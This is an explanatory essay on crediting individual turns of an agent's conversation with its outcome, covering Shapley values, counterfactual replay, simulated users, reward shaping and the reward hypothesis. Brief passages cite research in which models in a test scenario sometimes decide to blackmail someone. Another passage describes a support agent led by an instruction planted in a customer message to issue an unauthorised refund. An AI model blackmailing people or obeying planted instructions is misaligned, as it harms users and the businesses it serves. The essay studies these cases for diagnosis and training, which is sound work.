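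The support agent example has no other turns to average over, so the pair term is 0.4. In the Grabisch and Roubens system, single turns keep their Shapley values, so the question gets 0.2, the answer gets 0.5 and the pair gets 0.4, for a total of 1.1. The single-turn credits already add up to the full 0.7, so the pair term counts the interaction a second time.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal designed the Shapley-Taylor index to fix this. When it covers single turns and pairs, each turn gets only its stand-alone credit, and the rest goes to pairs. In the support example, the question gets 0, the answer gets 0.3 and the pair gets 0.4, which sums to 0.7. A reader can see that the question is valuable only with the answer. The rules in the table don't show this because they give each turn a single number.

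Crediting pairs as well as single turns makes the list of credits much longer, and it requires a somewhat arbitrary choice when three or more turns interact. A run of 64 turns has 2,016 pairs, and the credit for any larger interaction still has to be divided among the single and pair terms. Dhamdhere and colleagues assign it to the pair terms. If a task needs all three of its turns, each of the three pairs gets 1/3 and the single turns get 0. Tsai and colleagues object that this favors the largest groups too much, and they note that the usual axioms no longer determine a unique answer once pairs get credit. Their own index is the set of single and pair terms that best fits the coalition values while still matching the total. On the same three-turn task, it gives each pair 1/2 and each single turn -1/6. These credits also add up to 1, but turns that never do any harm get negative credit. A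 training method that needs one number for each turn would still have to divide the pair terms between turns.

#### Measuring how badly a sum fits

Verdinelli and Wasserman note that the Shapley value is also a best fit, an additive approximation to the coalition value fitted by weighted least squares. For the support agent, the approximation gives the customer's chances as 0.2, plus 0.2 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it answers. This is exact when the agent does both or neither. But it predicts 0.4 for asking alone and 0.7 for answering alone, when the true chances are 0.2 and 0.5.

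Kumar and colleagues measure how far an outcome is from being additive. They treat each set of turns as a corner of a cube with one dimension per turn. Each edge adds one turn to a set and carries the resulting change in value. For each turn, they find a function on the corners whose changes along the edges are as close as possible to that turn's own contributions on the edges that add it, and to zero on all the others. The turn's Shapley value is the function's value at the full set minus its value at the empty set. The turn's Shapley residual is the mismatch that remains on the edges. The residuals of all the turns are zero exactly when the outcome is additive.

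With only two turns, the length of each residual is half the size of the interaction. It is 0.2 for the question and answer, 0.5 for the substitutes and 0.6 for the clash, where both Shapley values are zero. Residuals are more informative in longer conversations. Kumar and colleagues compare a model that adds three inputs, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with one in which the second and third inputs have an effect only together, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three inputs equal 1 and their averages are 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. Removing the second input lowers the output by 1 in the additive model but by 2 in the other. Only the two interacting inputs in the second model have nonzero residuals.

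A residual signals that a credit may be misleading, but it doesn't supply a better one. Computing the residual exactly requires the value of every set of turns.

### Which objections concern efficiency

Most of the argument over the Shapley value comes from feature attribution and statistics, where credit is divided among a model's inputs instead of a conversation's turns. The method has three parts: a value for each coalition, or set of inputs; an average over all sets; and a fixed total that the credits must add up to. Critics often attack all three together, but several of the best-known objections don't apply to the fixed total.

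Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why importance should be additive at all, and suggest that it might not be when variables interact. This seems right about importance. The support agent's question is worth 0.4 to a finished conversation and nothing to an empty one, and neither figure has to combine with the answer's to make a particular total. The objection is weaker against shares, because anyone dividing a fixed amount has already accepted that the parts will sum to it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) make a similar point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, where they describe efficiency as part of framing the attribution problem, and attribution as a "forced linearization" of the model.

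*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a minimal axiom that conflicts more sharply with efficiency. It gives an input zero importance exactly when that input adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. In the paper's example of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, and someone interested in unique contributions may want to discount both. Applied to turns, the axiom gives zero to both the link and the typed-out information, while efficiency requires their credits to sum to 1, so no rule can satisfy both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated inputs first. Conversations are harder to filter because two messages can be perfect substitutes without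 resembling each other.

Efficiency, together with symmetry, also explains why the credits are zero in the clash and in the admissions rule. The total is zero and the two turns are interchangeable, so any rule that satisfies both axioms must give each turn zero.

Three of Verdinelli and Wasserman's other complaints are about the averaging. They see no reason to care how a measure behaves on the many sets of inputs that make poor models. They also object that the Shapley value takes a lot of computation and is hard to interpret, whereas leave-one-out is simply the loss from dropping an input. The support example shows why it is hard to interpret. Adding the question changes the customer's chances by 0 or by 0.4, depending on whether the answer is there, but its Shapley value of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any change that anyone could make to the conversation. The fixed total causes neither the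 heavy computation nor the difficulty of interpretation, though. The order-spoken rule's credits also add up to that total, yet each is the effect of one definite step, and 64 turns require only 65 expected outcomes.

One criticism of the Shapley value is that it can give irrelevant inputs more credit than relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs classifiers where this happens. It calls an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. One of its small examples has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output copies the second, and otherwise it copies the third. When the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0 and the third input is irrelevant.

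Huang and Marques-Silva define the coalition value of a set of inputs as the average output when those inputs are fixed and the rest vary freely. With nothing fixed the average is 0.5. Fixing the third input at 1 raises it to 0.75, because the switch might have pointed that way. The Shapley values come out at -0.25, -0.375 and 0.125. They correctly sum to -0.5, the drop from the average output to the actual one, but the irrelevant input has a credit of 0.125. (It takes their other classifiers to make an irrelevant input outrank a relevant one.)

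The third input gets credit because adding it to some sets changes their coalition value, so the null-player axiom doesn't apply to it. Efficiency isn't the cause. The Banzhaf value, which doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, also gives the third input 0.125, and an efficient rule could have divided the -0.5 between the two inputs that mattered. Other coalition values can give worse results. If absent inputs are set to 0 instead of varying freely, the third input gets 0.5 and the second, which the output copies, gets 0.

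Sundararajan and Najmi found the same dependence in a real dataset. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, of which it used only three. One common coalition value averages the model's predictions over patients who share the known measurements. Under this definition, the Shapley value also gave credit to the seven unused measurements. The unused measurements got zero when the coalition value instead replaced absent measurements with those of a fixed baseline patient. Both calculations satisfy efficiency. They argue that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless in practice because each way of defining absence gives its own Shapley value.

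Il Idrissi and colleagues base their defense of efficiency on this distinction. They argue that the four axioms govern only how a rule condenses the coalition values into one number per input, and that no such rule can make up for badly chosen coalition values. They drop the claim that symmetry and linearity justify using the Shapley value to explain models, but they would keep efficiency because it ties the credits to the quantity being explained. Sarpong and Commey, who call the coalition value the "value function", likewise say that it is often the most consequential choice in methods based on the Shapley value.

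An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues suggests that the choice of rule can matter a lot too. A model adds two inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley shares of the explained variation are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the ignored input receives some of the first input's credit. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 from the same coalition values. This supports efficiency, because it shows that a rule can keep the total and still give nothing to an input that does nothing. It is also some evidence against the claim that the coalition value is nearly all that matters.

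For conversations, however, the coalition value is the first thing to worry about. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging over similar cases gives every input equal credit when each value in the case at hand is unique in the data. Fixing any one input then singles out that case, so whichever input joins first receives all the credit, and each input comes first equally often. Conversation logs are like this because people rarely type the same message twice. A developer who estimated v(S) by looking up logged conversations that contain exactly the messages in S would therefore give every turn an equal share, whatever it had contributed.

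## How can anyone know what a conversation would have been without one of its turns?

If the support agent asked its question, no log contains the outcome of the conversation without that question. The same is true of almost every other coalition value, so a developer has to construct the missing conversation. They can delete the turn from the transcript, replace it with a different one, or go back to that point and continue with a simulated user. The same turn can get very different credit depending on the method.

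It would be easier to have a person or a model read the finished transcript and pick out the turn that mattered. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Models have also done badly at this. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method found the right step only about 14% of the time.

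### Deleting or replacing the turn

Suppose the agent asks which printer the customer has, the customer replies that it is an X200, and the agent sends the X200 instructions. A turn includes the reply that follows it, so deleting the question also deletes the customer's answer. In the remaining transcript, the agent sends X200 instructions to somebody who never mentioned an X200. The instructions are still correct, so a rater may well decide that the agent solved the problem. The question then gets no credit, even though it led the agent to the right instructions.

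Feature attribution has the same difficulty. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that a standard method fills the gaps in one person's census record with values from another's, which can produce a record of a husband who has never married. A model's output for an impossible record means little. The same worry applies to a reward model's score for an impossible conversation, including in methods such as SAVOIR, which trains dialogue agents using reconstructed dialogues.

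Tool use also causes problems, because deleting a turn doesn't undo its effects outside the conversation. If an agent issued a refund, deleting that message doesn't return the money, so the edited transcript no longer matches the customer's account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that an agent would not normally encounter a corrected history while the damage from the original one remains.

Replacing the turn at least keeps the conversation's back-and-forth intact. When Li and colleagues replaced a model's message with "Acknowledged", the model wrote new replies from there on. In a controlled set of 264 conversations, replacing all of the model's earlier messages this way raised the average score by 0.069. To check whether the shorter history explained the increase, they repeated the word to match the original length, and the increase was 0.068.

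However, the user's messages stayed as recorded, and Li and colleagues say their results leave out how users would have adapted. In the printer example, the customer's recorded reply would still name the X200 after "Acknowledged", and the agent would still send the right instructions. The chance of success would stay near 0.9, so the question would get a credit of about 0, even though the chance would have been 0.5 if the agent hadn't asked. A clarifying question helps by prompting the user's reply, so this method misses most of the question's value.

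Another option is to have the model write the turn again from the same point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this with inserting foreign text, using sentences in a model's written reasoning instead of turns. In their test scenario, models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. Sentences of doubt or ethical concern made little difference to the blackmail rate if they were handwritten or came from another model or context. Sentences with similar meaning that the model wrote itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. "Acknowledged" is also foreign text, so replacing a turn with it may understate how much the turn matters.

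Redrawing a turn changes the comparison, though, because the alternative is now whatever the agent usually does at that point. For the support agent that asks its question only half of the time, the conversation succeeds after 70% of redraws, so asking gets a credit of 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2. Once training has taught the agent to ask every time, every redraw is also a question, so the credit falls to 0 even though the question is still as useful to the customer.

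Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, deal with this by counting only redraws whose meaning differs from the original. That would restore the question's credit to 0.4 if the agent sometimes skips the question. If it never does, there are no redraws to count. An agent that doesn't ask at turn 2 may also ask at turn 3, which makes the question at turn 2 look dispensable. Macar and colleagues found that models often brought ideas back like this, so the researchers kept redrawing until the idea no longer reappeared. Planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

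### Continuing with a simulated user

Only a new conversation can show how the user would have responded without the turn. Real users can't have the same conversation again as if for the first time, so developers usually have a language model play the user.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulated customers are. They had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent, and compared these people with 31 simulators. On a 0-to-100 similarity scale that combines behavior, task success and ratings, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake.

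Credit depends heavily on how early the simulated customer gives information. If the customer names the printer in the first message, conversations succeed just as often without the question as with it, so the question gets no credit. It gets none for almost the same reason when the customer's messages stay as recorded.

Other errors may be less harmful, because credit is a difference between two conversations and an error that is equal in both cancels. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall rating of the agent by 18% of the scale, which wouldn't affect credit if the overestimate were the same in every conversation. But Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Removing a useful turn makes the rest of the task harder,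 so this error probably doesn't cancel. The agents' success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Checking the simulator beforehand may not catch every problem, either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gave a simulated user a bias towards one agent, which changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the four evaluation suites it examined detected the bias.

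When an agent uses tools, the developer also has to restore the agent's environment to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and ran a fixed program from there. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The saved states matched the originals except that they omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too removed every divergence. Copies restored from the same state had agreed with one another even without it, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. The error did not damage the final scores in this test, which involved no language model.

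### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, from June 2026, is a program for finding which step caused an agent's failure. In Shah's example, a message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

The program starts from a record of the run, which contains the agent's full input, its action and the tool's result at each step, and a score for the outcome. The developer then changes one step by sampling the agent's action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model from that step on. The agent makes all its later decisions afresh. Because those decisions are partly random, the program runs the continuation many times and reports how often it ends badly, with a confidence interval.

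To find the responsible step, the program redraws each step separately, keeping the earlier ones unchanged. But this redraws every later step too. Suppose the agent follows the planted instruction 30% of the time (an invented figure). This run ended badly, so the chance of a bad outcome starts at 1, and redrawing the decision lowers it to 0.3. Redrawing the order lookup also lowers it to 0.3, because the agent then has to decide again. The harmless lookup therefore seems to have an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the confirmation changes nothing, because the money has already gone. Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision.

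That rule identifies only one step, so it can't describe a failure that needs two. Shah built an artificial test with three steps in which the run ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each of them goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. When both have gone wrong, redrawing one and keeping the other lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3. Each step then has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects sum to 1.4. If the program redraws the other step either way, keeping one bad step instead of redrawing it raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. Each effect is now 0.21, and they sum to 0.42. As mistakes become rarer, the first sum approaches 2 and the second approaches 0, although the failure is the same.

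The Shapley value averages the two measurements. Shah defines v(S) as the chance of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. Each bad step gets the average of 0.7 and 0.21, which is 0.455. Together they get 0.91, the difference between the chance of failure with every step kept (1) and with every step redrawn (0.09). If mistakes were very rare, each bad step would get about 0.5.

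The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and about 0 for the third. Its estimates summed to 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91. The individual values are better evidence of accuracy than the sum, because an efficient rule can get the sum right even when the values of the intermediate coalitions are wrong. In another artificial test, where only the middle of three steps mattered, the simpler method identified that step.

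Shah planted the answers in both tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah gives no figure for how faithfully the program reproduces an actual agent's run. This omission matters because, as Shah acknowledges, commercially hosted models can respond differently to the same input even at their minimum randomness setting. The program also does not handle tools with real side effects, so it could not replay an actual refund.

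### Turns come in a fixed order

Some of the runs behind Shah's Shapley values would make little sense with a real agent. One keeps the refund as recorded but redraws the lookup, so the agent may refund an order it never looked up. The ordinary Shapley value needs such runs because it includes orderings in which the refund is added before the lookup.

Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, describe Faigle and Kern's 1992 version of the Shapley value for such cases. It averages only over admissible orders, in which every player joins after the players it depends on. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) gives an example with three players, where a group earns 1 if it includes player 1 and at least one other player, and nothing otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If player 2 can't come first,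 four of the six orders remain and the values become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Player 1 loses credit because it received the full 1 in both excluded orders.

This version of the Shapley value keeps the efficiency, linearity and null-player axioms but replaces symmetry. When a task succeeds only if all the required turns are present, each required turn's share of the credit is the proportion of admissible orders in which it joins last among them. If the required turns are a question and its answer, and the answer can only follow the question, the answer always joins last and gets all the credit.

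An irrelevant turn can also change the other turns' credit, a flaw that Algaba and van den Brink discuss. Suppose a task needs turns A and B, which can come in either order, so each gets 1/2. Adding a pleasantry that contributes nothing but can only come after A makes three orders possible: A, B, pleasantry; A, pleasantry, B; and B, A, pleasantry. B completes the task in two of them, so its credit rises to 2/3 and A's falls to 1/3.

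Frye and colleagues allow any weighting of the orders in which players join. They call the results asymmetric Shapley values, since all the axioms except symmetry still hold. Letting causes join before their effects, for example, gives more credit to root causes. In a model that predicts income from census data, a person's sex has a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it gets the most credit of any feature when it joins before marital status, occupation and working hours, which it helps to predict. An early turn that steers the later ones would gain credit in the same way.

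If time fixes the whole order, only one order is left. Frye and colleagues tried this on a model that detects seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 measurements. Credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 measurements, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten. Yet each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the early measurements are no more informative than the late ones. The early ones get more credit because they come first and the later ones add little to them.

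Following the spoken order has the practical advantage that every coalition is an opening part of the actual conversation, so nobody has to cut a turn out of the middle. But the developer still has to decide what happens after that opening part. If the conversation stops there, the support agent's question gets 0 and its answer gets 0.7, as before. If the agent carries on as usual, asking half of the time and always answering, the customer's chances are 0.7 before the question and 0.9 after it. The question then gets 0.2, and the answer gets 0 because the agent was certain to give it. Both calculations follow the same order and both add up, but the total is 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

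### Credit for routes not taken

Requiring credits to sum to the value of the result, a condition called efficiency, can prevent them from reflecting how else the agent could have reached its goal. *It Pays to Brag?* proves this for a creator who can obtain a result by several routes, such as building on somebody else's software library or writing everything from scratch. If credits are also never negative and satisfy additivity or the weaker condition of diminishing returns, the credits for the chosen route cannot depend on the other routes.

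This can reward a bad choice. Suppose the version built on the library is worth 1, entirely because of the library, and the version written from scratch is worth 0.1. Under the null-player axiom, the creator gets 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so a creator who cares only about credit will write the worse version. The result also applies to rules that follow chronological order.

Dropping the condition of diminishing returns makes a solution possible. *It Pays to Brag?* suggests dividing the total equally among everyone who could have contributed by some route. The creator then always gets the same fraction of the total, so does best by making the total as large as possible. The drawback is that the creator gets this fraction even when the library contributed everything.

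The proof doesn't apply to every conversation, because it assumes that an extra contributor never lowers the value, which is false for the two clashing fixes. It also takes the coalition values as given, and a developer can still define those values using routes the conversation didn't take. Causal Agent Replay does this whenever it redraws a step.

### The number of runs

A conversation of n turns has $2^n$ coalitions, so ten turns give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for three small skills, which are files of instructions that an agent reads before a task. The players are the blocks of text in each file. Deleting a block is more natural than deleting a turn from a transcript, because the agent actually performs each task from the start with the shortened file. The three skills had 9, 10 and 11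 blocks, which gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Testing each version on three tasks took 10,752 runs.

Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing those that ranked highest by leave-one-out or by how well they performed alone. The comparison somewhat favors the Shapley value because it measures average success across all versions that lack the removed blocks. By that measure, the single block whose removal does the most damage is always the one with the highest Banzhaf value, which, like the Shapley value, averages a block's effect across versions. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing a block from the complete file.

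The values look sensible. A piece of code that told a scheduling agent when to consider a different machine got 0.116. A sentence explaining why Word splits up text got -0.019, so the agent did slightly better without it. Liu and colleagues describe the interactions between blocks as largely additive, but they warn that this kind of credit is hard to interpret in tightly coupled workflows. If the whole workflow fails without one step, a high value may mean only that later steps depend on it, and many conversations have the same kind of dependence.

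For longer skills, Liu and colleagues tested only a sample of versions, chosen to give the most information about the blocks whose effects were still uncertain. They limited the sample to three times the square of the number of blocks, or 300 versions for ten blocks, and got closer to the exact values than other sampling methods did with the same number of versions. For a run of 64 turns, the same limit would be 12,288 versions. The method needs fewer runs because it reuses earlier results in many comparisons. Shah chose not to reuse results across orders, because that would hide the randomness of the runs and make the estimates look more certain than they are.

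Sampling only some of the orders introduces error, and each run adds its own randomness. This randomness is a severe problem in long conversations. If 64 turns share a total credit of 1, the average is about 0.016 per turn. Where success is about as likely as failure, estimating one turn's credit with a standard error of half that size takes roughly 8,000 comparisons between runs with and without the turn. Estimating all 64 takes about half a million runs for a single conversation, even if neighboring comparisons share their results. Using only the spoken order removes the error from sampling orders, but averaging out the randomness still takes about as many runs.

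## Does dividing a reward among turns change which policy is best?

Efficient rules give the support agent's question different amounts of credit, but a developer who only wants the best agent may not need to choose among them. The same policy is best under every division, including the one that gives the entire reward at the end, as long as two conditions hold. The rewards for the turns must add up to the outcome in every possible conversation, and the training method must maximize their sum without discounting later rewards.

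Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, made this their first theorem, and the proof takes one line. Let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy π produces the trajectory τ. This probability depends on how the agent and the customer behave, but not on how the developer later divides the reward. If $r_t(\tau)$ is the reward for turn t and R(τ) is the outcome, then

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\sum_t r_t(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau) = E_\pi[R]$$

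Dividing a reward among turns doesn't change any policy's expected total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision problems return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Even if a language model can learn only some of the possible policies, the best of those also stays the same.

Rewards can add up across turns even when the turns interact, because the reward for one turn can depend on earlier turns. For the support agent, the total starts at 0.2, the customer's chances without any help. Asking the question adds 0, answering after the question adds 0.7, and answering without it adds 0.3. The total is 0.2 if the agent only asks, 0.5 if it only answers, and 0.9 if it does both, which exactly matches the customer's chances in each case.

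The Shapley value also gives the right totals, but a developer can't always assign it as the conversation goes along. The question gets 0.2 if an answer follows, but 0 if the agent asks and then stops, because there is nothing to divide. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division causal if each reward depends only on events up to that turn, so the Shapley division here is not causal. The theorem covers both kinds, but many training methods credit an action only with the rewards from that turn onwards. This omits nothing relevant when the division is causal, because the agent can no longer change its earlier rewards. Under the Shapley division, however, answering also raises the question's reward by 0.2, and these methods don't credit the answer with that increase.

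The totals have to match in every conversation the agent could produce, not just in the logged ones. A learned reward model's totals will usually be slightly off. If they are never off by more than ε, the policy that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, since the model can overrate the first by up to ε and underrate the second by up to ε. Asking before answering is 0.4 better than only answering, so errors below 0.2 cannot reverse that order.

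Subtracting a baseline doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the agent can't influence the baseline. The baseline can be a fixed number or depend on the customer's first message. But if it is the average score of whichever policy the developer is evaluating, every policy has an expected total of zero and they all tie.

Discounting can cause more serious errors. A learner that discounts multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of ten-turn conversations and another succeeds in 60%. If the whole reward arrives at the end, discounting shrinks both policies' values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But if the division assigns the first policy's 0.9 to the tenth turn and the second policy's 0.6 to the first turn, then with γ = 0.9 the better policy is worth about 0.35 and the worse one 0.6, and the learner picks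 the worse one. The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that considers only each turn's own reward.

### Paying for progress

An older result explains how to handle discounting. Developers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The developer chooses any function Φ, called the potential, which gives a number to every situation. For an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′, the extra reward is

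$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the learner discounts these rewards and adds them up over T steps, each potential cancels against the next, like the sections of a folding telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the task is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent does not choose its starting state. The cancellation works because the formula uses the same γ as the learner. If the learner discounts, adding the plain difference Φ(s′) - Φ(s) to its reward would leave a remainder that depends on the route.

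Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary unless the developer knows more about the environment, because any other extra reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form.

Shaping adds rewards to the outcome, while a division replaces the outcome, but every causal, efficient division is also potential-based shaping of the final outcome. This holds without discounting if the situation is the whole conversation so far and the potential Φ is the total credit assigned so far. Shaping then adds each turn's credit at that turn. At the end, the outcome is added and Φ drops to zero, which subtracts all the earlier credits. The last turn receives the outcome minus those credits, which equals its own credit because the credits in an efficient division sum to the outcome. Conversely, Arjona-Medina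 and colleagues show that shaping is a special case of redistributing a reward if the potential is zero at the start and the end. A developer can always meet this condition by adding an artificial first and last situation.

Shaping can still change how long learning takes. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora considered learners that keep an estimate of how good each action is. A learner that uses the potential for its initial estimates makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without the potential and receives the shaping rewards instead. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one slows it down because the learner has to correct for it.

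### Scores that depend on the worst or best moment

Some scores do not look like sums at all. A company might judge a conversation by its worst turn, and customers may judge it by its peak and its end. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for such cases. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be scores for the individual turns and let f be the rule that combines them. After every turn, apply f to the conversation so far and pay the change:

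$$r_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The first turn's reward is its own score, and each later turn's reward is the change in f, so the rewards add up to the final value of f. If f is the minimum and the turns score 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.8, -0.2, 0 and -0.3, which sum to 0.3. The third turn gets 0 because a good turn can't raise the minimum set by an earlier bad one. The same method works for the peak-end rule. For discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4, the average of the peak and the most recent rating is 2, then 5, 8 and 6, so the changes are 2, 3, 3 and -2.

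Computing these changes requires some memory of the earlier turns. The minimum requires only the lowest score so far, and an average requires the running total and the number of turns. Nägele and colleagues add this memory to the situation the agent sees, because the agent also needs it to choose well. In their smallest example, the agent tries to maximize the lower of two rewards, the first of which is 1 or -1 by chance. The agent then chooses between a safer option and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and -2 with probability 0.1. If the first reward was 1, the gamble is the better choice, with an expected minimum of 0.7. If it was -1, the minimum can no longer rise, and the gamble can only lower it, to -1.1 on average. An agent that had forgotten the first reward could not choose correctly in both cases. A language model usually has the whole conversation in its context, so it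 needs no additional memory.

Using the exact objective helped in one of their larger tests and had mixed results in another. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. Agents penalized for the top speed itself found better trade-offs than agents penalized for the sum of squared speeds. For investing, the objective was the Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Agents that maximized the exact ratio reached 13.3 in the training years, while agents that maximized the usual approximation reached 10.5. In the test years, the first group reached 0.51 and the second 0.53, so the advantage didn't carry over.

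One can also leave the rewards alone and change the learning rule. In *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) wanted a molecule-design program to find the single best molecule instead of many good ones. Under their rule, an action's value is the larger of its immediate reward and the value of what follows. They tested it on a small map of gold mines, where one route yields 27.5 in total and another yields 26.8 but passes the richest mine, worth 9. Ordinary learning led to the first route and the new rule led to the second.

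However, this approach can give the wrong value when rewards are random. Gottipati and colleagues prove convergence for a rule that takes the larger of the current reward and the average of what may come later. Suppose the current reward is 1 and the next is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Without discounting, the expected maximum is 1.5, because the agent ends up with 2 half of the time and 1 otherwise. The rule gives 1, because the average next reward is also 1. Rewarding each change in the maximum gives 1 now and then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected total is the correct 1.5.

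### What the reward hypothesis settles

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which it is true.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, then some utility function u gives every history a value, and the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. The reward for a new step t after history h can then be

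$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where h · t is the history with the new step added. This is the same construction that Nägele and colleagues use, and with it the hypothesis becomes trivial. Any goal that satisfies the axioms is a sum of rewards, as long as each reward may depend on the entire history.

The hypothesis becomes harder to satisfy when the reward may depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such rewards exist exactly when the preferences satisfy one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that for every step t and any two histories A and B,

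$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where t · A is history A with the step t placed before it, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. In other words, an earlier step can preserve or shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't enlarge it.

The support agent's question does enlarge the gap between answering and staying silent. Suppose each step consists only of the agent's message. Without the question (t), an answer (A) is better than silence (B) by 0.3. After the question, it is better by 0.7, so γ(t) would have to be about 2.3. No reward that depends only on the agent's latest message can represent this outcome. A reward that also depends on the customer's latest message may be able to, because "It's an X200" shows that somebody asked.

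All of this concerns whether suitable rewards exist. Bowling and colleagues point out that the history-dependent reward may require a complete memory of the past, and that an observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. The result also gives no reason to think that a particular division is fair or easy to learn from. Some goals also violate the axioms. For example, a company might want high average customer satisfaction but also small differences between customers. A score for a single conversation can't capture how much scores vary across conversations.

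### Moving the reward to the turn that earned it

Two divisions can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how quickly an agent finds it. If asking a question earns a reward of 0 and answering afterwards earns 0.7, the agent has to learn that the 0.7 depended on the question. Some methods learn this by passing information back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates these methods need to correct their estimates grows exponentially with the delay. Other methods average complete outcomes, and everything that happens between the action and the outcome adds noise.

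RUDDER tries to remove the delay. Let $q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected outcome if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy π. The ideal reward for each turn is the change in this expectation:

$$r_t = q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The first turn gets $q^\pi(s_0,a_0)$, since nothing comes before it. These rewards telescope, so their sum is the expected outcome of the finished conversation. The support agent gets this telescoping credit when its turns join in the order spoken and it otherwise behaves as usual.

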